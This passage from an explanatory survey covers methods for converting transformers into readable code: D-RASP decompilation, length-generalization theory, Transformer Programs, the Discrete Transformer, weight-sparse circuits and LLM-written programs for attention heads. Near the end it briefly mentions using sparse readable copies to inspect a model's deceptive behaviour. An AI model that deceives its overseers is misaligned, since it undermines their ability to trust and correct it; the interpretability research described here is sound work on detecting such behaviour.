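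Every program starts with two activation variables, token and pos. Each is a list of 0s with a single 1. If the alphabet is a, b and c, token is 0, 1, 0 wherever the input has a b. In the same way, the place of the 1 in pos gives the position. Four operations build everything else:

- Select compares a query variable q at position i with a key variable k at position s, and returns q(i)ᵀ A k(s). A is a table stored in the program. If q and k are both token, the entry in row a and column b is the score with which an a attends to a b. Select can also score the keys alone.
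- Aggregate adds up one or more selectors, turns the totals into proportions with a softmax, and averages a variable over the current and earlier positions in those proportions. With no selector, all these positions count equally.
- Element-wise operations apply any function to the variables at one position, as a feed-forward layer does.
- Project multiplies a variable by a table to give a score for each possible next token. The program adds the scores from all its project lines to make its prediction.

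The softmax lets a D-RASP program divide its attention unevenly, as trained heads do.

### An exact translation, if layer normalization is linear

The translation applies to networks with the same design as GPT-2. At each position, such a network adds a list of weights for the token to a list of weights for the position. If the tables E and P store these lists, the first layer receives E·token + P·pos. A head multiplies this sum by Q to get its query and by K to get its key, then multiplies the query by the key. Multiplying out the two sums gives four terms, and each becomes a select line:

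| Query | Key | Table in the program |
|---|---|---|
| token | token | EᵀQᵀKE |
| token | pos | EᵀQᵀKP |
| pos | token | PᵀQᵀKE |
| pos | pos | PᵀQᵀKP |

The rows and columns of these tables stand for tokens or positions, regardless of how many dimensions the network uses internally. This makes them much easier to read than the weights, because a single internal dimension usually has no clear meaning.

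The head's output mixes information about tokens and positions, so the program stores it as two variables, the average of token and the average of pos. For later layers, the program likewise has one variable for each path that information can take through the network. For example, one variable holds the information that travels from token through the second head in layer 1 and then the first head in layer 2 to reach layer 3.

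The difficulty is layer normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream before each part of the network reads it. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers x and divides by the list's standard deviation:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) × γ + β,

where γ and β are learned and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The variance depends on everything in the stream at once, so the contributions of token and pos no longer separate into four terms. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with a constant γ′:

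(x − mean) × γ′ + β.

Huang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact for any network in which this replacement makes no difference. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned language models to work without the division, with little loss of performance. But Huang and colleagues do not fine-tune the networks they decompile, so they have to test whether the replacement makes a difference in each one.

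### How 56 lines become 16 million

A network with one layer and one head translates into 13 lines: four selects, two aggregates, one element-wise operation, five projects and the final prediction. Larger networks have much longer translations because every head makes a new version of every variable. With four heads per layer, the two starting variables become ten, and giving each variable its own element-wise function doubles this to 20. Each further layer multiplies the number by ten, so four layers produce 20,000 variables.

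The number of selectors grows even faster, because each head needs one for every pair of variables. In the fourth layer, each head compares 2,000 variables with one another, which takes four million select lines. A one-layer network with four heads translates into 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer translates into 16,201,616. By the same calculation, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

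### Cutting the program down

Most of these lines have little effect on the predictions. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant, so the part that receives it can no longer respond to the input through that connection. They train all the gates together to minimise

difference from the original predictions + λ × expected number of open gates,

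where a larger λ gives a shorter program. Training needs gates that can change gradually, so an undecided gate sometimes passes on a random mixture of the signal and the constant. The same training sets the constants γ′.

Pruning in three stages avoids writing out millions of lines. The gates in the first stage control connections between whole heads and feed-forward layers, so closing one can remove thousands of lines. The second stage divides the surviving connections into separate paths with their own gates, and the third prunes individual selectors.

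During the second stage, the method also tries to split the feed-forward layers into functions of single inputs. A function f(x, y) is hard to inspect because any combination of x and y may matter, so the method trains small networks f₁ and f₂ and tries to replace f(x, y) with f₁(x) + f₂(y). In the published programs, 88 per cent of the feed-forward operations have a single input.

The remaining lines still contain large tables of learned numbers. The method tries to replace each table with a primitive, a named operation from a hand-written library. Primitives for select include "same token", "previous position" and "every third position". Those for feed-forward layers include returning the input unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. The method accepts a primitive if the program then matches the network nearly as well as before. If no primitive fits, it simplifies the table by pushing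 its entries towards zero and whole numbers. For a feed-forward layer, it displays sample inputs and outputs for a person to interpret.

Primitives replaced 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the project operations and 19 per cent of the feed-forward operations, so most operations in the published programs are still learned tables or functions without a name.

Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with many values of λ and keep the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90 per cent of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. They apply this threshold before substituting primitives, and the substitution can push a program below it. The average match was 95 per cent both before and after substitution, but one program for counting fell from 94 to 86 per cent. Another, which finds the majority in each of three interleaved strings of bits, fell from 92 to 80 per cent.

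### The most frequent letter in "o b r o"

One of the tasks was to name the most frequent letter in a string. With clearer variable names, the extracted program is:

```
share = aggregate(token)
scores = project(share, same_letter)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Suppose the input is a start marker, the letters o, b, r, o and a separator. The network must give its answer at the separator. Line 1 has no selector, so it averages `token` over all six positions, which gives each symbol's share of the input. Line 2 multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 and ignores the start marker and the separator.

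| | o | b | r | Start marker | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Score | 3,333 | 1,667 | 1,667 | 0 | 0 |

After the softmax, o gets practically all the probability. The program has to ignore the markers because in a string with only one letter, the letter and both markers would each have a share of one third.

Huang and colleagues extracted this program from a one-layer network and a four-layer network, reducing translations of 56 and 16,201,616 lines to the same three lines.

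### Copying a string and counting brackets

The program for copying a string without repeated symbols carries out the two steps described earlier. Slightly condensed, it is:

```
before = select(query=pos, key=pos, key == query - 1)
mark = aggregate(before, token)
match = select(query=token, key=mark, key == query)
following = aggregate(match, token)
scores = project(following, same_symbol) + end_bias
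prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Lines 1 and 2 make the marks, and lines 3 and 4 find the matching mark and copy the symbol there.

The start and end of the string need special treatment. Suppose the string is "d a c b". At the separator, a special rule in line 3 selects the position marked with the start marker, which holds "d". After the network has written the final "b", the position marked "b" holds the separator. Line 5 ignores separators, so the small constant end_bias determines the prediction, and the program outputs the end marker.

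Another network learned strings of brackets nested at most four deep. At each position it had to indicate which symbols could come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. The extracted program has four lines. It averages token over all positions so far, applies one element-wise function and turns the result into a yes or no for each symbol. The function appears to follow three rules:

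- An opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker.
- A closing bracket is allowed if there are more opening than closing brackets.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

The start marker occurs exactly once, so the program can use its share as a unit for counting, as in the RASP program for the letters of "tart". After "(((", the shares are 3/4 for opening brackets, 0 for closing brackets and 1/4 for the marker. Since 3/4 is less than 4 × 1/4, the program allows a fourth opening bracket. After "((((", the shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. Since 4/5 is not less than 4 × 1/5, the program does not allow a fifth.

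No primitive matched this function, so the researchers worked out the rules from sample inputs and outputs. The rules also ignore the order of the brackets, so they would allow a string to end after ")(", which is not properly nested. This does not count against the program's fidelity, because the researchers trained and tested only on valid strings.

### Results on 28 tasks

Huang and colleagues used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as length-generalizing if it was right on at least 90 per cent of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. For each task they trained networks with many combinations of settings and kept the one that generalized best, so the table shows favourable cases rather than typical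 networks.

| | Length-generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not length-generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and parity (deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s). Two of these networks had not fully learned their tasks even on short inputs, where the parity network was right 94 per cent of the time and the addition network 50 per cent. They provide little evidence about whether a network that has fully learned its training data contains a program.

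Short programs can also hide a lot of detail. The sorting program has five lines, but the first needs a table with more than 22,500 entries because the task uses about 150 different numbers. The table sets how strongly each number attends to every other, favouring numbers slightly larger than the current one. People can still understand the table because it has a clear pattern, but the program would be just as short without one.

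Decompilation can also reveal changes in a network's algorithm that measuring its accuracy would miss. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two points in its training. The network was trained to copy strings in which single symbols could repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols could not. After 3,300 steps, it compared the two symbols of each pair separately, using attention alone. By the end of training, its accuracy had hardly changed, but a feed-forward layer now combined three neighbouring symbols into one variable with more than 4,000 entries.

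### Short programs and longer inputs

The tests on longer inputs come from a conjecture by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* They propose that a transformer is likely to length-generalize on a task if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length. The solution must have a short program in RASP-L, a version of RASP that restricts the use of positions. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs.

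Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to count on sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. They also rewrote parity and addition so that both had short RASP-L programs, and transformers then generalized much better on them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across tasks, because they used their conjecture to decide what to change. But they intended the conjecture only to predict behaviour, and did not claim that trained weights resemble those of a compiled program.

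*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made the conjecture more precise and proved a version of it for an idealized learner. This learner picks a transformer that is close to the simplest of those that give the right outputs on inputs up to half the maximum length. If the task has a suitable program, the chosen transformer is correct up to the full length once the maximum length is large enough. Ordinary training does not search in this way, and the proof does not give a sufficient length for the training inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no general algorithm can calculate one.

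Much of this theory uses C-RASP, a RASP variant based on counting. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded values and without pos, can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP. In experiments from *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers generalized reliably on languages that C-RASP can express and failed on the others. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive theory available but points out a paradox. The theory predicts that transformers will generalize on each of a family of languages related to parity, because C-RASP can express them, but transformers may need an astronomical number of examples to do so.

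*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so a task may be hard for it to learn even if a short RASP program can solve it. Huang and colleagues' own experiments give this view some support. They trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights.

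| Task | Length-generalized | Decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

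Counting has a short program, yet only one of the ten networks trained on it generalized. The last two columns show that networks with different circuits can have the same program. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter decompiled to the same three-line program, although pruning had left seven different circuits. A D-RASP program does not record which head or layer performs each operation.

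### Whether failure means there is no program

Huang and colleagues think that networks that do not length-generalize probably contain no short program, only a tangle of heuristics. In a summary for a wider audience, they present it as a general result that these networks cannot be decompiled.

The ten-seed experiment contradicts the general claim. Two networks for interleaved majorities were decompiled although none generalized, and at least one network for copying backwards was also decompiled without generalizing. At least three of the networks for copying strings without repeated pairs generalized but could not be decompiled. Generalization and decompilability are strongly linked, but at least six of the 80 networks are exceptions.

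Huang and colleagues also tested whether the method fails because it tries to reproduce erratic behaviour on long inputs. They took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly on the longest inputs, and required the programs to match them only up to length 50. Three of the six could then be decompiled, which showed that they did contain a short program for inputs up to that length. For the other three, the match was still close to zero once layer normalization was made linear, which fits the researchers' own explanation better.

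The most informative failures are the five formal languages on which networks generalized perfectly but could not be decompiled. Each has a short program that would work at the lengths tested:

| Strings in the language | Network | A short program could use |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets nested at most three deep | 1 layer, 1 head | The bracket program above, with 3 in place of 4 |
| "aaaa" repeated any number of times | 2 layers, 1 head | The distance from the start, modulo 4 |
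| "abab" repeated any number of times | 1 layer, 1 head | The same distance and the current symbol |
| 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row | 2 layers, 2 heads | The last two symbols |
| 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | 1 layer, 1 head | The latest symbol other than 2 |

A network need not use the program a person would write, so this alone does not prove that the method missed something. There is also a theoretical reason to expect failure on the last language, since C-RASP cannot express that language at unlimited length. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network scored 100 per cent on it only because their test inputs were not hard enough.

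The brackets are harder to explain this way. The method succeeded at depths 2, 4 and 12, and depth 3 is not a different kind of task. The depth-3 network also has only one layer and one head. If its layer normalization were linear, its complete translation would have 13 lines before any pruning, and a language that could express the real normalization would need only a few more. So the network does have a short program, at least as measured in lines, and the method failed because its assumption about layer normalization did not hold. The library of primitives did not cause any of the five failures, which all occurred before the method reached that step.

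Huang and colleagues also pruned the undecompiled networks with their original layer normalization. Most still needed a large share of their connections, which suggests their mechanisms are not especially simple. But in a network with so few parts, keeping most of the connections still leaves a short program. Dividing by the standard deviation is non-linear, and a small network may use it in its calculation. Training more depth-3 networks from different seeds would show whether this one was unusual, but the researchers report such repeats only for the algorithmic tasks.

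The absence of a short program is a reasonable explanation for some of the networks that failed on long inputs. For the five languages, a limitation of the method is at least as likely, and for the depth-3 brackets it is the better explanation.

### Small networks with one task each

All these networks had at most four layers, four heads per layer and 256 internal dimensions, and each learned a single task. They also used absolute positions, meaning that the network learns a separate list of weights for each position and adds it to the token's list. The four-way split of a head's scores depends on this addition, so the translation would have to change for the many current language models that represent positions differently. Huang and colleagues chose absolute positions because the theory of length generalization is most developed for them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers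 (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that C-RASP, with additions for positions, also predicts well which tasks such networks generalize on.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model probably has no short RASP program, because it has learned grammar, facts and many different tasks. They consider it more plausible that it contains short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have already found pairs of attention heads in language models that work like the copying program, but nobody has yet used D-RASP to extract such a program from a language model.

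## Training networks that are built to convert into code

Huang and colleagues decompile transformers that were not trained to be decompiled. The alternative is to restrict the network before training, so that any weights training can find correspond to a program, or at least to something readable. This makes conversion easy and sometimes exact, but the restrictions make training harder, and the method produces a new network rather than decompiling an existing one.

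### Transformers made of named variables

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a transformer whose residual stream holds separate, named variables. Each part of a Transformer Program writes a new variable, usually a categorical one, into its own slot, so the outputs of different parts don't overlap as they can in a standard transformer.

An attention head reads three variables: a query, a key and a value to copy. Its rule pairs each possible query value with exactly one key value. Each position attends to the nearest position with the paired key value, or to the first position if there is none.

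Suppose the input is "a1b2b2a", and the network has to output the number that followed the earlier "a". In the trained network, the first head's rule pairs each position with the one before, so the head copies the previous symbol. The second head pairs the final "a" with the position whose copied symbol is "a", which holds the 1. The network starts with two variables, token and position, and each head adds another.

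Friedman and colleagues also include heads that count matching positions, and feed-forward layers that read two variables and work as lookup tables. If each variable has eight possible values, a table has 64 entries. For each possible answer, a final classifier adds up learned weights for the values of all the variables, then outputs the answer with the highest total.

### From mixtures to single choices

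Ordinary training changes weights a little at a time, but a head either reads a variable or does not. During training, Friedman and colleagues therefore let each head read a mixture of the variables. Option i gets the weight

exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

where sᵢ is a score that training adjusts, gᵢ is random noise that makes the network try different options, and τ is called the temperature. If s + g is 2 for one option and 1 for another, the first gets 58 per cent of the weight at τ = 3 and practically all of it at τ = 0.01. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over the course of training, then keep only the most probable option for each choice. Fixed rules turn the resulting network into Python that computes exactly the same outputs.

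The discrete network can be much worse than the mixture it came from. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such a mixture to add numbers of up to two digits. Partway through training, the mixture got 90.5 per cent of the sums right, but the program extracted at that point got 14.2 per cent. By the end of training, accuracy was 56.1 per cent.

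Friedman and colleagues think the main problem is searching for the program, since they can often write a perfect Transformer Program by hand when training fails to find one. They tested this by training networks to reverse strings of up to 16 symbols. Networks that started from random weights got about 24 per cent of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention rules and the choice of variables by hand and left the rest to training, two of three networks reached 99.9 per cent. When they also left the second head's rule to training, accuracy fell to 40 per cent or less.

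### Short inputs and long programs

The main tests used seven tasks with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. In double histogram, the network must count how many different symbols occur as often as the current one, and in frequency ranking it must list the symbols from most to least common. In the bracket tasks, it must label the string so far as balanced, unfinished or invalid at each position. Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with a wider range of network sizes and counted how many complete answers were right. The table shows the best program for each task.

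| Task | Tokens right (Friedman and colleagues) | Lines of Python (Friedman and colleagues) | Tokens right (Lee and colleagues) | Whole answers right (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting each symbol (histogram) | 100.0% | 160 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sorting | 99.8% | 635 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reversing | 99.8% | 713 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| One kind of bracket | 99.3% | 892 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
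| Two kinds of bracket | 99.1% | 733 | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 423 | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Frequency ranking | 75.7% | 666 | 82.9% | 16.5% |

Standard transformers did better on most of these tasks. When Friedman and colleagues raised both the maximum length and the number of symbols to 16, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest case. The results were closer on language tasks. The best Transformer Program scored 76.1 out of 100 at finding names of people, places and organisations in news reports, while the best standard transformer scored 70.5. On three of four text classification tasks, the two scored within a point of each other, but a method that ignores word order did almost as well, so those tasks are a weak test of a transformer.

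The line counts are what remains after automatic simplification, which had already cut one program from 9,975 lines to 892. They include the basic library functions. By comparison, the D-RASP program for sorting has five lines, although it keeps its rules in a large table where a Transformer Program writes them out. Many of the rules are also heuristics. One head in a sorting program includes these two:

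```
def matches(query_position, key_symbol):
    if query_position in (1, 2):
        return key_symbol == "1"
    if query_position in (3, 4, 5, 6):
        return key_symbol == "4"
```

Near the start of the output, the head checks whether the input contains a 1, and later it checks for a 4. If the number is present, it becomes a more likely output at those positions. The program sorts by adding up the results of many such checks.

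This makes mistakes hard to explain even when every line is visible. Lee and colleagues studied a frequency-ranking program that received 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 and output 4, 4, 1 instead of the correct 4, 3, 1. One head correctly counted four 4s. For the second place in the ranking, the other clues together gave the answer 3 a score of 15.9 and the answer 4 a score of 15.8. The count then lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program chose 4. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 heads and feed-forward parts, and Lee and colleagues did not work out its full ranking algorithm.

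In a simpler case, the code explained an error that testing had missed. A histogram program with a perfect test score returned 6 when given seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but 7 was not among its possible answers because no training example had required it. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, and all five were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

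### Formulas from the Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) wanted shorter programs that could also handle decimal numbers. Every variable in their Discrete Transformer is a single number. Each head copies one number from one position, and tiny feed-forward networks, which usually take two numbers and return one, do all the arithmetic. As in Transformer Programs, training starts with mixtures of options and lowers the temperature, here from 10 to 0.1. Towards the end, training shifts to a version of softmax that can give an option a weight of exactly zero.

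To convert the trained network into code, Zhang and colleagues use each head's attention patterns to test whether it always copies from a fixed number of positions back, or copies the largest or smallest of the last few values. For each feed-forward network, they record inputs and outputs and run PySR, a symbolic regression program, to find a formula. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its definition and dropping variables with very small weights.

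One network had to report whether exactly one of the last two bits was 1. If x is the current bit and p the previous one, the extracted program computes

v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61,

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p.

Multiplying this out gives about 0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01. The printed constants are rounded, and the program's actual error is tiny, so Zhang and colleagues simplify the result to x + p − 2xp. This formula is exactly right, giving 1 if only one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise.

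Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark. The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of them, compared with 21 for MIPS. The other four were motion in a magnetic field (0.02), a task involving division by 3 (0.67), balanced brackets (0.98) and binary addition (0.99). The comparison leaves out many of the tasks that MIPS failed, because Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks whose rules can be written with ordinary operators. Tasks that need memory were also easier in one respect, because the network could read its own earlier answers. For example, it could keep a running total by adding each new number to the last total.

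The clearest advance over MIPS was on five tasks with decimal numbers, such as a moving average and a damped oscillation, which MIPS cannot handle. The extracted formulas had typical errors between 0.0000004 and 0.009.

Restricting the network further can change which algorithm it learns. A network that had to find the larger of two numbers, p and x, normally computed p + ReLU(x − p). When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head. Restrictions can also prevent a network from learning a task. A small Discrete Transformer could not learn the parity of three bits when each feed-forward network had two inputs, but it could when each had three. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer, and their sequences usually had only ten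 numbers.

### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restrict the network much less. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread one concept across many places or mix many concepts together.

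This method returns circuits rather than code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still performs well when every other part is frozen at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted the training text equally well.

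One of these circuits decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. The first feed-forward layer produces two signals at the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
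3. The head copies the second signal to the last position. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

In RASP terms, the circuit selects the opening mark and aggregates its type. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw in full. Its neurons and attention channels have 41 connections in all, but the other 32 are not used in this task.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this explanation is right, an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two brackets. A very long nested list should lower the average and make the model close it with only one. Gao and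 colleagues found both mistakes. They produced the second mistake in the complete model as well as the circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability. Successful predictions about new inputs are much better evidence for an explanation than the small size of a circuit.

### Circuits that pruning can invent

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on English stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also found that the search can produce circuits the model does not use. One test arbitrarily defined the correct next word as "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. No model would have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

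In a second test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person also works. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 0.81. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near 0, so they evidently implemented the wrong rule.

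Drori blames the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. Drori set unused parts to zero, but thinks that setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit from the full model badly damages performance on its task. This shows that the parts matter, but not that they do the same thing in the full model as in isolation.

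### Explaining one weight at a time

One way to avoid this problem is to study single weights in the complete model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and found where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python conditions describing those places, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

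The test for each condition restored the weight only where the condition was true. This had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to undo no more than 25 per cent. The condition also had to be false at least half the time, because one that is always true would explain nothing, and it had to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable condition |
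|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights still have no reliable condition for when they matter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most of the parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they are counting the zeros, which do nothing. Some of the unexplained weights may depend on meaning or on distant words, which short conditions on nearby tokens cannot capture. Even a complete set of conditions would not be a program, because the conditions don't describe what each weight computes.

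### What each kind of network gives up

| | Transformer Programs | Discrete Transformer | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Python that matches the final network exactly | Python with formulas fitted to the network's parts | Circuits that people have to interpret |
| Range of tasks | Short algorithmic tasks, labelling and classifying sentences | Arithmetic, logic and simple physics on short sequences | Predicting the next token in Python code |
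| Main cost | Accuracy falls sharply with longer inputs and more symbols | Each part can do only simple operations | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an equally capable dense model |

Methods that come closer to exact code work on a narrower range of tasks. Only the weight-sparse models are general language models, and nobody has converted them into programs. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand and spent about a day on each, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple.

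Gao and colleagues accept that the extra computation would rule out weight-sparse training for frontier systems. Better training methods could reduce it, but part of it comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On the H100, a widely used chip, the circuits for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights do not fit into solid blocks. Gao and colleagues argue that even a purpose-built chip could not process them as quickly, because it would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable.

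### Readable copies of dense models

Sparse models may not need to compete with dense models, since a sparse model could instead serve as a readable copy of a dense model that is used in practice. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside of the method, accepted to get clean circuits.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges, which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. There is a bridge before every attention and feed-forward layer. Training rewards accurate translation, as well as predictions that stay close to the dense model's when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. If the bridges work, a change to a readable part of the sparse model should have a matching effect on the dense one.

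They tested two such changes on a dense model with four layers. In the first, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark. Once translated, the change steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. In the second, they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also worked, but the effect was weaker.

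The two hand-picked changes suggest that both models represent the type of quotation mark in ways a bridge can translate, but they don't establish that the sparse model is a faithful copy, because the dense model may use that information differently. A copy must also be able to do whatever it is meant to explain, so copying a frontier system in full would bring back most of the computation. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest copying only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. That would take less computation, but the circuits could be far larger than any they have interpreted. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this point in a comment on Leo Gao's forum announcement of the work (2025), where he wrote that a model's high-level goals presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels.

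Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely using neurons as using the features that researchers train separate networks to extract. If so, researchers may be able to take dense models apart directly, without training sparse copies of them.

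## Replacing parts of pretrained language models with code

Language models such as GPT-2 learn from large amounts of general text, which makes them much harder to decompile than networks trained on a single task. Even the smallest GPT-2 is far too large for anyone to write out its full D-RASP translation. Researchers therefore write programs or find circuits for parts of a language model and leave the rest unchanged.

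Besides their size, language models are hard to decompile because they have to represent more features (properties of the text, such as "this word is a verb") than their activations have dimensions, so features must share dimensions. Suppose a model stores three features in two numbers, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A neuron that reads along the first direction receives 1 when the first feature is present and −0.5 when either of the others is. A ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, so the neuron works as long as the features rarely occur together. But all three features change the first of the two numbers, so any weight that multiplies this number helps to process all three, and studying that weight does not isolate one behaviour.

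### A Python function for each attention head

An attention head is a convenient part to start with, because anyone can compare its attention matrix with the output of a program. Hayes and colleagues use a second language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to write the programs:

1. They run the model under study on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record each head's attention matrices.
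2. For each head, they list the strongest links between tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. For one GPT-2 head, the list shows nearly every token attending to itself.
3. The second language model writes a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a complete attention matrix. The function can use standard libraries for mathematics and grammar.
4. The second model sees the sentences on which its function did best and worst, and revises the function once. Hayes and colleagues keep whichever version does better on new sentences.
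5. They try all the programs written for a model's heads on every head in that model, and give each head the program that fits it best.

They score a program by its overlap with the head. If A is the head's attention matrix and B is the program's,

overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ) ÷ Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ),

where both sums run over every entry. Suppose a sentence has two tokens, and the second token gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.4 to itself. The program sends all attention to the first token:

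```
def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    attention = np.zeros((n, n))
    attention[:, 0] = 1
    return attention
```

| Attention | Head | Program | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 to token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From token 1 to token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 to token 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| From token 2 to token 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.6 | 2.4 |

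The overlap is 1.6 ÷ 2.4, or 67 per cent. The first row always matches because the first token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself. In general, if a program puts a share m of the attention in the wrong place, the overlap is (1 − m)/(1 + m). An overlap of 69 per cent therefore means about 18 per cent of the attention is in the wrong place.

The final library has 1,664 programs, one for each head in GPT-2, TinyLlama, Llama-3B and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Producing them cost about $150. The mean overlap was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 for TinyLlama and 79 for Llama-3B. BERT's heads were harder to match. The paper's appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61 per cent) and TinyLlama (67 per cent), so the exact figures are uncertain. A substantial share of heads scored below 60 per cent.

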